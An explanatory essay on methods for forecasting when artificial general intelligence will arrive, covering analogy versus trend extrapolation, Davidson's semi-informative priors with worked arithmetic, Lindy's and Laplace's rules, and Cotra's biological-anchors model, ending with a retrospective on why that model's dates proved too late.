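# Analogy, extrapolation and unknown obstacles in estimating when general AI will arrive

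## Two ways to estimate when general AI will arrive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do virtually any cognitive task about as well as a human. Forecasters have no settled method for predicting when somebody will build it, but they mostly do one of two things. Some reason by analogy with a process they judge similar, such as the development of earlier technologies, the working of the human brain or evolution. Others measure how fast AI is improving and extend the trend until it reaches a chosen level. Both methods require some idea of what general intelligence requires, and nobody can show that the list of requirements is complete.

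The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, points out in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* that scientists and engineers have been far better at judging whether a technology is feasible than at judging when the breakthrough will come.

### Timeline estimates and their targets

A *timeline estimate* is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level. The forecaster spreads probability over many years and may assign some to "never". People usually quote the median, which is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, and the 80% interval, which runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

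These distributions nearly always have a long right tail, meaning that the late dates stretch much further from the median than the early ones do. One reason is that AI that does not exist yet cannot arrive before today but could easily take a century. *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 Forethought essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, illustrates the shape with a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028, yet he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Anyone who hears only "2030" will probably imagine a year or so either side and miss most of what Kokotajlo believes. Some people also think AI of this kind may never arrive. In a survey at a 2011 conference on machine intelligence,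 mentioned in Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 essay for MIRI, five of 35 participants expressed some degree of confidence that human-level AI would not come at all.

Serious current forecasts differ by decades. Among those in the Forethought essay, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, forecasts AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, formerly of the research group Epoch AI, gives a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Different definitions explain some of the spread in the field, but little of the gap between these two forecasts, since Amodei's target looks at least as demanding as Erdil's.

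Survey forecasts can depend heavily on how the target is worded. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but for "full automation of labor" it was 2116, 69 years later, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues checked. The two targets are logically almost identical, because machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The review treats full automation as a target that also requires economic deployment, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both questions. So at least part of the gap seems to come from the wording, which is a reason to be wary of any single survey date.

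Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it becomes part of widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. These events can be years apart, so a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right.

Even a careful definition of general AI leaves borderline cases, so two forecasters could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether general AI had arrived. In the Forethought essay, Ord compares this to hikers climbing into a cloud. The cloud is a good landmark from the valley, but in the first haze the hikers cannot agree whether they have entered it. Ord thinks AI is already in the haze. He notes that a February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that the best existing systems should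 count as AGI, though he sets the bar somewhat higher.

### Both methods on one tunnel

Suppose a crew is digging a road tunnel 3,000 metres long, and after 30 weeks the town wants to know when it will finish. An engineer could look up ten other tunnels of similar length through similar rock. Their crews took between 70 and 160 weeks, with a median of 95, so she would estimate that this crew will finish in week 95. Or she could use only the crew's log, which shows that it has dug 900 metres in 30 weeks, or 30 metres a week. At that speed, the remaining 2,100 metres will take another 70 weeks, and the crew will finish in week 100.

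When she looks up other tunnels, she is using the *analogical method*, which means estimating the date from how another process that she judges similar went or what it needed. Here the source process is the finished tunnels, the claimed similarity is their length and rock, and the feature she carries over is the duration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an analogical argument as one that starts from accepted similarities between two systems and concludes that they share a further one. The conclusion usually does not follow with certainty, and the amount of support it gets varies widely. One weak case in the entry is Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets might have inhabitants because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does. Known differences matter as well as similarities. If the ten older crews used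 explosives and this one has a boring machine, the engineer has to decide whether their 95 weeks are still a useful guide.

A forecaster who reasons by analogy can carry over to AGI either a duration or an amount of something, such as the computation a brain performs. With an amount, the forecaster must then convert it into a date.

Reading the log is the *extrapolative method*, which estimates the date by extending a measured trend until it reaches a chosen threshold. The engineer needs a measure (metres dug), a rate (30 a week) and a threshold (3,000). *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) describes how the economist Robin Hanson did the same for AI in 2012. Hanson asked AI experts how much progress towards human-level ability their field had made in the past 20 years, extended their answer, and estimated that reaching that level would take a century or longer. For example,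 if the field had covered 10% of the distance in 20 years, the other 90% would take 180 years at the same speed.

The method gives a second reason for the long right tail. Suppose the engineer is unsure of the crew's future speed and thinks 20 metres a week is as likely as 40. At 40, the remaining 2,100 metres take 52.5 weeks, which is 17.5 weeks less than her estimate. At 20, they take 105 weeks, which is 35 weeks more. Because she divides the distance by the speed, symmetrical uncertainty about the speed skews the possible finishing dates later.

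The assumption of constant speed is contentious for AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a long-running dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the history of technology, but Modis thinks he is looking at the middle of an S-curve, which climbs in much the same way and then levels off.

The tunnel is easier to forecast than AI in one important respect, because a surveyor has measured its length. In an essay for MIRI, Muehlhauser asks for a measure on which progress is predictable and some level robustly implies human-level AI, but he knew of none in 2013. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. The trend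 in perplexity is easy to extend, but nobody can work out beforehand which perplexity corresponds to which quality of chess, let alone to general intelligence.

### Hybrids

If no surveyor had measured the tunnel, the engineer could take a typical length from nearby tunnels and divide it by her crew's speed. This would be a *hybrid* estimate, which takes its threshold from an analogy and its rate from a trend. Many real forecasts are hybrids. Kurzweil's 1999 forecast is probably the best known. Erdil recounts that Kurzweil put the brain's computing power at about 10^16 operations per second, applied Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years), and predicted human-level AI in 2029. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model is a much more elaborate hybrid.

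A hybrid forecast can be wrong because of its analogy or its extrapolation. Erdil's own figure for the brain is 10^15, a tenth of Kurzweil's. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, so if computing power doubles every two years, the choice of brain figure moves the date by between six and seven years, even if the trend is exactly right.

Erdil recommends extrapolation for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, and reasoning from the brain and other first principles for tasks it does very poorly or not at all. Chess fits his rule. In 1989 programs already played well, and their strength had risen steadily for two decades. Muehlhauser reports in an essay for MIRI that David Levy asked participants in that year's World Computer Chess Championship when a program would beat the human world champion. One named the correct year, 1997, while 13 named earlier years and 28 named later ones.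 People who extended the trend, including Kurzweil, came very close. But "beats the world champion" is an unusually clear threshold, so the example supports extrapolation in chess more than extrapolation to AGI.

### Why this is not the outside view against the inside view

The forecasting literature also uses the terms *outside view* and *inside view*, which readers may take for the same distinction. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo contrasted the two in a 1993 paper on risk-taking. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Inside vs. outside view*, someone taking the inside view predicts from an understanding of the details of the problem, and someone taking the outside view predicts from how similar past situations turned out. The engineer's use of the ten tunnels is a typical example of the outside view. The tunnels form a *reference class*, the set of past cases from which a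 forecaster takes a base rate.

People have since come to use the phrases more loosely. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021), Kokotajlo listed things he had heard people call the outside view, including reference classes, trend extrapolation, deference to experts, and the feeling that a claim is too weird to be true. Cotra's model was on both that list and his list for the inside view. Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class, and proposed dropping the phrase.

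The split between analogy and extrapolation runs across the older one, as the table shows.

| | Little causal detail | Much causal detail |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical | How long ten similar tunnels took | What the brain computes, and what a machine would need to match it |
| Extrapolative | A line through past scores, extended | The same line, with an argument for why that quantity drives progress |

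An analogy with the brain can involve a lot of neuroscience, which makes it a detailed inside view, while a trend line alone uses no causal knowledge.

Analogies also differ from reference classes. Kokotajlo's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, with fewer cases and a looser resemblance. A useful test of whether a new case fits a reference class is whether it differs from the past cases no more than they differ from each other. After ten tunnels through the same hills, an eleventh passes this test. AGI is much harder to fit because nobody has built one, so every set of past cases consists of something else.

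### Hurdles, listed and unlisted

A *hurdle* is a capability or discovery that general intelligence requires and present systems lack. In the tunnel analogy, it is a stretch of rock that the crew cannot dig through at its normal speed. Forecasters can be ignorant about hurdles in several ways, which affect the estimated date differently.

They may have listed a hurdle without knowing how hard it is. The engineer's boreholes show a fault at 1,500 metres, but she cannot tell whether crossing it will take three weeks or thirty. In AI, long-term memory is such a hurdle. Sarma and colleagues cite 2025 work in which Dan Hendrycks and others scored GPT-5 at 57% of the way to a well-educated adult's range of abilities and singled out memory as a critical deficit. People can argue about how long such a hurdle will take to overcome and put a range on it.

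A forecaster may also list an item that turns out not to be a requirement, as when the engineer allows six weeks for drainage works and then finds that the rock is dry. In a 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. Erdil points out that deep learning, in which a system learns from data, proved them wrong within a decade, since language models now do many tasks although no human understands their internal computations. A forecaster who had allowed years for writing the rules could have removed those years from the estimate.

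An *unknown hurdle* is an obstacle that no forecaster has listed. Suppose that at 1,800 metres the crew runs into 200 metres of crushed, waterlogged rock that no borehole had touched, and digs through it at 5 metres a week. That stretch takes 40 weeks instead of the fewer than seven the engineer expected, and the finish slips from week 100 to week 133. The log of the first 900 metres contained no hint of it. Her estimate from other tunnels, week 95, is also wrong, but how badly depends on what happened in those tunnels. If none of the ten crews met such rock, their tunnels differed from hers in the way that mattered. If two or three did, their delays are already part of the spread from 70 to 160 weeks, and week 133 falls inside it. Similarly, an estimate from the log allows for bad rock only if the crew has already dug through some.

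Surprises can also be good. The paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) opens by comparing technological development to crossing a foggy forest in which boulders block some of the paths. A traveller who finds one path blocked cannot see whether others are open, so should neither declare the forest impassable nor promise a way through. Similarly, the crew might break into a natural cavern and save weeks of digging. But with 70 weeks of work left, a cavern can save at most 70 weeks, while there is no limit to how long bad rock could delay the crew.

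## Estimating from the history of other technologies

Nobody has built AGI yet, so a forecaster has to rely on the history of other ambitious projects and on the long, so far unsuccessful attempt to build AGI itself. Davidson (2021) worked out how to combine the two into a probability in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, which funds work on the risks of advanced AI. His definition of AGI also requires that the programs cost no more than a human doing the same work.

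He poses roughly this problem. Someone went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, which most people count as the start of AI research. Every year since then, this hermit has been told how many AI researchers there are, how much computation they use, and that nobody has built AGI. In 2021, how likely should the hermit think it is that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036? The hermit has never heard of chess programs or language models, so the answer is only a *prior*, a starting probability to adjust for more specific evidence.

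### Each year as a failed attempt

Davidson treats AI research as a series of *trials*, each of which could have produced AGI but did not. In the simplest version, a trial is one calendar year. Every trial has the same unknown chance of success, so each failure is a reason for the forecaster to lower their estimate of that chance.

The forecast needs three more inputs. The *start date* is when failures begin to count, which is 1956 in the main version. The *first-trial probability*, f, is the chance the forecaster would have given to success in the first trial. The number of *virtual successes* sets how fast failures lower that chance for later trials. The term "virtual" comes from picturing the prior as a record of imaginary trials. With f = 1/300 and one virtual success, it is as if the forecaster had watched 300 of these trials before 1956 and seen one succeed.

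With one virtual success, the rule is short. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

1 / (1/f + n).

By 2020 there had been 64 failed years. If f is 1/300, the chance of success in 2021 is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. To find the chance by the end of 2036, the forecaster first multiplies the chances of failing in each of the 16 years from 2021: 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379. Most of the terms cancel, leaving a 363/379, or 95.8%, chance of failing in all 16 years. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is therefore about 4%.

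Because the fractions always cancel like this, there is a shortcut. The chance of success within the next m trials is

m / (b + n + m), where b = 1/f − 1.

Here b is the number of trials within which the forecaster originally gave even odds of success. With f = 1/300, b is 299, so in 1956 she would have given AGI even odds of taking more than 299 years.

With a different number of virtual successes, v, the forecaster divides n by v in the rule for the next trial. Suppose f is 1/100 and 50 years have failed. The yearly chance falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/600 with a tenth of one, and 1/105 with ten. Davidson thinks 1/600 is an overreaction, because 50 failures are not very surprising to someone who started at 1/100. Such a big drop would make sense only if AGI had to be either very easy or very hard. He also thinks the estimate changes too little at 1/105, and he prefers values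 of v between 0.5 and 1. The choice makes little difference when f is small. At f = 1/300, half a virtual success gives a 3.6% chance of AGI by 2036, compared with 4.2% for one.

### Laplace's rule and why Davidson rejects it

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the past N days. His *rule of succession* gives (N + 1)/(N + 2). Applied to AGI after 64 years of failure, it gives a 65/66 chance that the next year also fails, and so a 1/66 chance of success. Laplace's rule is the rule above with f = 1/2. This makes b = 1, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/(1 + 64 + 16), or about 20%.

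Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have made early success too likely. It gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, although ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. A forecaster who corrects that early optimism has to lower the later probabilities too. The result also depends on the length of a trial, because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success however short it is. The chance of AGI in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

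The table shows how much depends on f, with yearly trials from 1956 and one virtual success.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% |
| 1/50 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 0.5% |

No value of f gets the answer above 20%, because 64 failures outweigh any amount of initial optimism. But for someone who started at 1/300, they only lower the yearly chance to 1/364. A long record of failure is therefore a decent argument against great confidence that AGI is close, but it does little to show that AGI is very far away. Anyone who ends up at 1% by this method must have thought AGI looked extremely hard before the research began.

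### Lindy's rule

A simpler rule, *Lindy's rule*, uses only age. Under this rule, something that has lasted *a* years has probability *t*/(*a* + *t*) of ending within *t* more years. It therefore has an even chance of lasting another *a* years.

To derive it, suppose something has lasted *a* years and you have no idea how far through its life it is. You treat the share of its life that has passed as equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. It ends within *t* more years only if its whole life is at most *a* + *t* years, which means that the share passed is at least *a*/(*a* + *t*). The probability of that is 1 − *a*/(*a* + *t*), or *t*/(*a* + *t*).

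The search for AGI had lasted 64 years in 2020, so Lindy's rule gives a 16/80, or 20%, chance that it would end within another 16. This is almost exactly Laplace's answer, because Lindy's rule is the shortcut formula m/(b + n + m) with b set to 0, and Laplace's is the same formula with b set to 1. If the trials are months, Laplace's extra 1 is only a month, and the two rules converge as the trials get shorter. A forecaster who uses f = 1/300 is in effect applying Lindy's rule to a search that has already lasted 64 + 299 = 363 years.

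In Davidson's example of how this reasoning goes wrong, somebody sees a building that has stood for a month and guesses that it will stand for another month. The guess is silly because most buildings last much longer, and everyone knew this before the builders started. Lindy's rule leaves out such knowledge, and b puts it back in. The rule works better for something that has already outlasted all expectations, since b is then small compared with a.

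### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The forecast therefore depends mostly on f, which Davidson estimates by analogy. He uses four reference classes, each of which suggests a value or a limit for f.

| Reference class | Reasoning | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven past successes took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most informative |
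| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | With about ten under way, expecting many to arrive each decade would be absurd | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in all of history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of a solution in the next year | About 1/170 | Least informative |

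The conservative reading of the first class gives a 25% chance of AGI within the first 100 years of effort, and the optimistic reading gives a 50% chance within 50 years. These durations already include the time projects lost to unforeseen obstacles. For the third class, he assumed that a transformative development is more likely in years with more technological progress, so the millennia of slow progress before industrialization count for less.

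The data on conjectures, collected by the research group AI Impacts, are the best behind any of the four arguments, but Davidson doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. He calls all four arguments "fairly weak" and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a best guess of 1/300, "perhaps higher".

### Other start dates, and trials that are not years

The start date matters less than one might expect. With f = 1/300, counting from the first digital computer in 1945 gives a 4.1% chance by 2036, and counting from 2000, roughly when a brain's worth of computation first became affordable, gives 4.8%. One could also count from about 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then. But a year in ancient times should count as much less than a full trial, because technology moved very slowly. Davidson weighted the years by population, economic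 growth and technological progress, which gave between 139 and 220 trials before 1956 and a chance of about 3% by 2036, compared with 0.2% if every year counted equally.

The definition of a trial matters more. AI research has been growing unusually fast, which a count of calendar years doesn't capture. So in a second version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent in the field so far. Davidson chose percentages because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort required. If every researcher-year counted equally, the field's exponential growth would concentrate most of the probability in a period of about 20 years.

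He then assumed that the yearly version was right for a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. AI papers had been growing at about 11% a year, so he counted each year of AI research as about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 past years then count as about 160 trials and the next 16 as about 40. The shortcut formula gives 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%, which is double the yearly figure.

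In a third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system so far. In 2020 the largest system was the language model GPT-3, whose training took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of computation) and cost about $4.6 million. Davidson expected computation to become 100 times cheaper by 2036, and considered scenarios in which the largest training run would cost $100 million or $100 billion.

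To get f for these trials, he had to decide how much extra computation counts as much as a given amount of extra research. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 5.5 doublings. The field's total researcher-years had doubled about once in that time, so he counted five doublings of computation as equal to one doubling of research. This gives a 7% chance of general AI by 2036 with the less expensive training run and 13% with the more expensive one. His central estimate for this version is higher, at 15%, because he averaged in three other estimates based on amounts of computation derived from the brain and from evolution.

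His overall estimate mixes the three versions, starting with 30% weight on each and the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then lowers the weight of any version that would have made AGI likely by 2020. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Pessimistic inputs throughout give 1% and 5%, and optimistic ones give 18% and 35%. In the central version, the chance reaches 10% in about 2044 and 50% some time after 2100, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022).

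If forecasters allow that AGI may be impossible, starting out very optimistic can leave them with a lower estimate. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 gives a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and uses yearly trials. If her f is 1/50, she ends up with a 7.9% chance of AGI by 2036. If it is 1/10, she ends up with only 5.9%, because 64 failures are so surprising to her that she now thinks AGI is probably impossible. Davidson takes this as a further reason to keep f low.

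### The reference class problem

Any case belongs to many classes, whose base rates can differ widely, and there is no agreed way to choose among them. Philosophers and forecasters call this the *reference class problem*. AGI can be classed as an ambitious technology, a hard problem in computer science, or a step in the automation of work. Davidson's reviewers suggested several classes he had not used. One was extremely hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, making cheap gold from lead, and flying to the moon. Another was based on the time between the first idea of a technology and its realisation, as from Babbage to Turing for computers, or from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers for flight. He was not sure what values of f these would give. The ancient ambitions would presumably give a lower value, since people have reached the moon but have not achieved immortality.

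He replies that a forecaster can use several classes instead of picking one, weigh each by its relevance, and hope that many weak arguments together narrow the range. He also answers the worry that the method would give a respectable probability to finding the philosopher's stone. He says every input would be lower or less favourable in that case, because no serious field is looking for the stone, the search began much earlier, and most experts think finding it is impossible.

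This seems sensible, but it doesn't solve the problem. The weights come from intuition, and moving f from 1/1000 to 1/50 multiplies the answer by eight. Epoch AI also singles out the choice of reference classes as having a very large effect on the conclusions. The classes are also vague. Words like "ambitious" and "serious" fit many different targets, so a somewhat harder or easier definition of AGI would probably leave f unchanged. Davidson concedes this. Anyone who chooses f today also knows that AGI did not arrive in the first 64 years. If that knowledge leads them to choose a lower f, they count the same failures twice, first when choosing f and again when updating on them.

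### Remembered successes

The most informative class is biased because its eleven examples are all successes, and people remember the goals a field reached better than the ones it quietly gave up. Davidson acknowledges this selection effect and tries to correct for it in his conservative estimate.

The correction changes the estimate a lot. Without it, a median of 75 years means that b is 75, and the chance by 2036 is 16/(75 + 64 + 16), or 10%. Suppose instead that for each success on the list, a comparable field tried and never succeeded. Then only a quarter of attempts had succeeded after 75 years, which makes b 225 and the chance 5%. With three such failures for every success, b is 525 and the chance is under 3%. Davidson's 4% lies between these last two cases, so it is a plausible correction. But nobody has counted the failures, so nobody knows which case is closest to the truth.

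For further work, Davidson suggests counting how often scientific fields achieve their central aims and testing the method on things that people in 1920 expected to be a big deal in the 20th century. The conjectures suffer less from this bias because the data include problems that are still open, but conjectures are also the class that least resembles AGI.

### A constant chance, and a first trial nobody can point to

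A constant chance per trial is unrealistic because it implies that, at the start of research, AGI was more likely to arrive in the first year than in any later one. Real projects have to get through many stages, so their chance of succeeding in the early years is close to zero.

Davidson replies that this matters less by 2020 than one might think. He built models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, and held the chance of AGI in the first 100 years at 25%, as f = 1/300 implies. The chance by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with 100, because these models move probability from the early years, when AGI had almost no chance, to later ones. He suspects that any reasonable alternative would change the answer by less than a factor of two, though he admits his argument for this is not conclusive.

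The reply works only if the forecaster does not know how many achievements remain. Suppose she is sure that three are still missing, that 64 years of effort have failed to produce any of them, and that they are independent. Even if she gives each one Laplace's generous 20%, the chance of getting all three by 2036 is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. By 2120 it is 22%, so this is an argument against an early date more than against AGI this century. The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If researchers had already managed 997 of 1,000 requirements, the last three would still be no easier under this model than before, whereas in practice one breakthrough often helps with the next.

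The "first trial" is also hard to define. Nobody made a single attempt at AGI in 1956 that either worked or didn't, and a year is an arbitrary unit. Davidson therefore chooses f and the length of a trial together. For example, a forecaster might decide that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in the first 20 years. With yearly trials this makes b 180 years, and with monthly trials it makes b 2,160 months, which is also 180 years, so the forecast stays the same. Changing f can similarly offset a change in the start date. In the version weighted by technological progress, starting in 5000 BC with f = 1/100 is exactly equivalent to starting in 1956 with f = 1/239.

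So the forecaster can ignore the first trial and think only about b. This resolves the arithmetical objection, but it leaves open how long a sensible person in 1956 should have expected AGI to take, which no experiment can settle.

### What the prior is worth now

Some people argue that AGI has already arrived. If it had not arrived by the end of 2025, Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%, a figure he worked out in advance for readers who thought they could rule out the next few years. In the yearly version with f = 1/300, the chance falls from 4.2% to 11/(299 + 69 + 11), or 2.9%. Almost all of this drop comes from the window shrinking from 16 years to 11, since five more years without AGI only lower the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/369.

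Neither figure reflects what AI systems have learned to do in the meantime, because the hermit never hears about it. The method excludes evidence such as GPT-5's score on the test by Hendrycks and others. In 2021 Davidson thought that the state of AI was a reason to go below the prior for the next few years, since no system came close to humans at running a company, writing a novel or doing scientific research. A forecaster today would have to check each of these again. Davidson also says that the method is less useful when people can measure how far a project has come, as a fraction of the whole, and how fast it is moving.

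The prior still matters after better evidence turns up. Suppose a forecaster thinks the progress since 2020 is 20 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. (The 20 is invented, and people disagree enormously about what it should be.) By Bayes' rule, she multiplies her prior odds by 20. If she started with f = 1/300, her 2.9% becomes 37%. With f = 1/1000 she would go from 1% to 17%, and with f = 1/100 from 6% to 57%. Two people who agree about recent progress could therefore disagree about whether AGI by 2036 is more likely than not, because they started from different reference classes.

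## Estimating from brains and evolution

Davidson's reference classes resemble AGI only loosely, whereas the human brain resembles it in the most important respect, because it already does what forecasters want a machine to do. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain, but engineers work much faster, so that duration isn't a useful guide to when AGI will arrive. Forecasters instead take a quantity from the analogy, nearly always an amount of computation, and ask when computers will be able to provide it.

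### Moravec's forecast

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, made the best-known early forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, recounts it in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). Moravec estimated how much computation the retina does, because scientists understood it better than any other part of the brain, and from this estimated that the whole brain does 10^13 operations per second. He then extended the trend in computing power, concluded that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and predicted human-level AI for the same date.

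Supercomputers reached it in 2008, so Moravec had the trend almost exactly right, but AGI did not follow. By 1999 he had moved his date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model by the group behind *AI 2027*. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used the same method around 2000 and, like Kurzweil, predicted the late 2020s.

Moravec's argument has an obvious gap, because a computer as fast as a brain still needs a suitable program. A human brain gets its abilities from decades of learning, and before that from evolution, and the figure of 10^13 operations per second includes neither. Yudkowsky remembers somebody on the internet trying to fill this gap in about 2006 by adding up the computation in every brain that lived before modern humans. The total was around 10^43 operations, so this person concluded that AGI was a very long way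 off.

### Cotra's anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Draft report on AI timelines* is the most thorough attempt to estimate how much computation learning requires. Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, warned that her numbers were still "very much in flux". She defines *transformative AI* as a single model that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimates how much computation it would take to train this model with the algorithms of 2020, and then when somebody could afford that much.

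Nobody knows how much computation "trained" the human brain, or even what "trained" should mean here. Cotra therefore used six interpretations, which she called *biological anchors*. The table shows Epoch AI's summary of the median for each and the weight she gave it.

| Anchor | What training would take | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
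| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from examples lasting seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 35% together with the long horizon |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with examples lasting hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with examples lasting weeks to decades | 10^37 | 35% together with the short horizon |
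| Evolution | The computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. A billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds, so a total of 10^41 FLOP implies a few thousand FLOP per second for each worm. Larger animals each do far more computation, but there are too few of them compared with worms to change the total much.

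The raw value of the lifetime anchor is suspiciously low, though the anchor seems the natural one to use. At Erdil's figure of 10^15 operations per second, a brain does about 10^24 FLOP in 32 years, only three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Cotra's median is ten thousand times higher. The reasons Epoch AI gives for a higher figure include that human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's, and that a low figure would imply AI of about 2020 already had a good chance of being transformative.

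The three neural network anchors get most of the weight. They start from the brain's processing speed and use machine learning research to estimate how much training a comparable network would need. The hard part is estimating the *effective horizon length*, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. This may be as short as one sentence if the task is to judge whether that sentence is true, or as long as months if the task is to run a company.

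To see how the pieces multiply, suppose the network does 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience, which is Kurzweil's figure for the brain. In Yudkowsky's description of Cotra's model, training takes 10^13 rounds. If each round covers nine hours of experience, or about 3 × 10^4 seconds, the total is

10^16 × 10^13 × 3 × 10^4 = 3 × 10^33 FLOP.

Cotra's median for the medium horizon is ten times this. The horizon could plausibly be anything from one second to 10^9 seconds (about 30 years), and she named it as her largest source of uncertainty.

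### From a target to a date

Cotra then extended three trends. She assumed that from 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, also up to a limit. Together, these trends multiply *effective compute* (computation used in training, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) by about 2.5 each year. She expected faster growth before 2025, while companies caught up with what they could already afford.

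The result was roughly an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded her median to 2050.

So this is a hybrid forecast, in which biology fixes how far there is to go and the trend supplies the speed. Ignoring the limits, the number of years is

log(required FLOP ÷ current FLOP) ÷ log(yearly growth).

The next table applies this to each median, starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. The 3.6x and 10.7x columns use annual growth rates from a later retrospective on the forecast.

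| Anchor | Years at 2.5× a year | Years at 3.6× | Years at 10.7× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Short horizon | 21 | 15 | 8 |
| Genome | 24 | 17 | 9 |
| Medium horizon | 28 | 20 | 11 |
| Long horizon | 34 | 24 | 13 |
| Evolution | 44 | 31 | 17 |

The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion in compute. The dates they imply are 33 years apart if available compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, but only 13 years apart if it grows by a factor of 10.7. Faster growth makes the choice of anchor matter much less, but an error in the growth rate shifts the date for every anchor.

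A reader commenting under Cotra's announcement praised the framework for assuming very little. For instance, someone who thinks data will be the bottleneck can raise the requirement and replace the algorithmic trend with one for data. This flexibility is a strength, but it also allows the framework to produce almost any date, depending on the forecaster's inputs.

### What went wrong, according to the retrospective

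In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander asks why Cotra's careful forecast now looks about 20 years too late. Drawing on John Crox's 2025 report card for a descendant of Cotra's model, he writes that Cotra expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it actually grew by a factor of 10.7. He puts the distance to AGI at about 12 orders of magnitude (a factor of 10^12), which takes 22 years to cover at the expected rate and 12 years at the actual rate.

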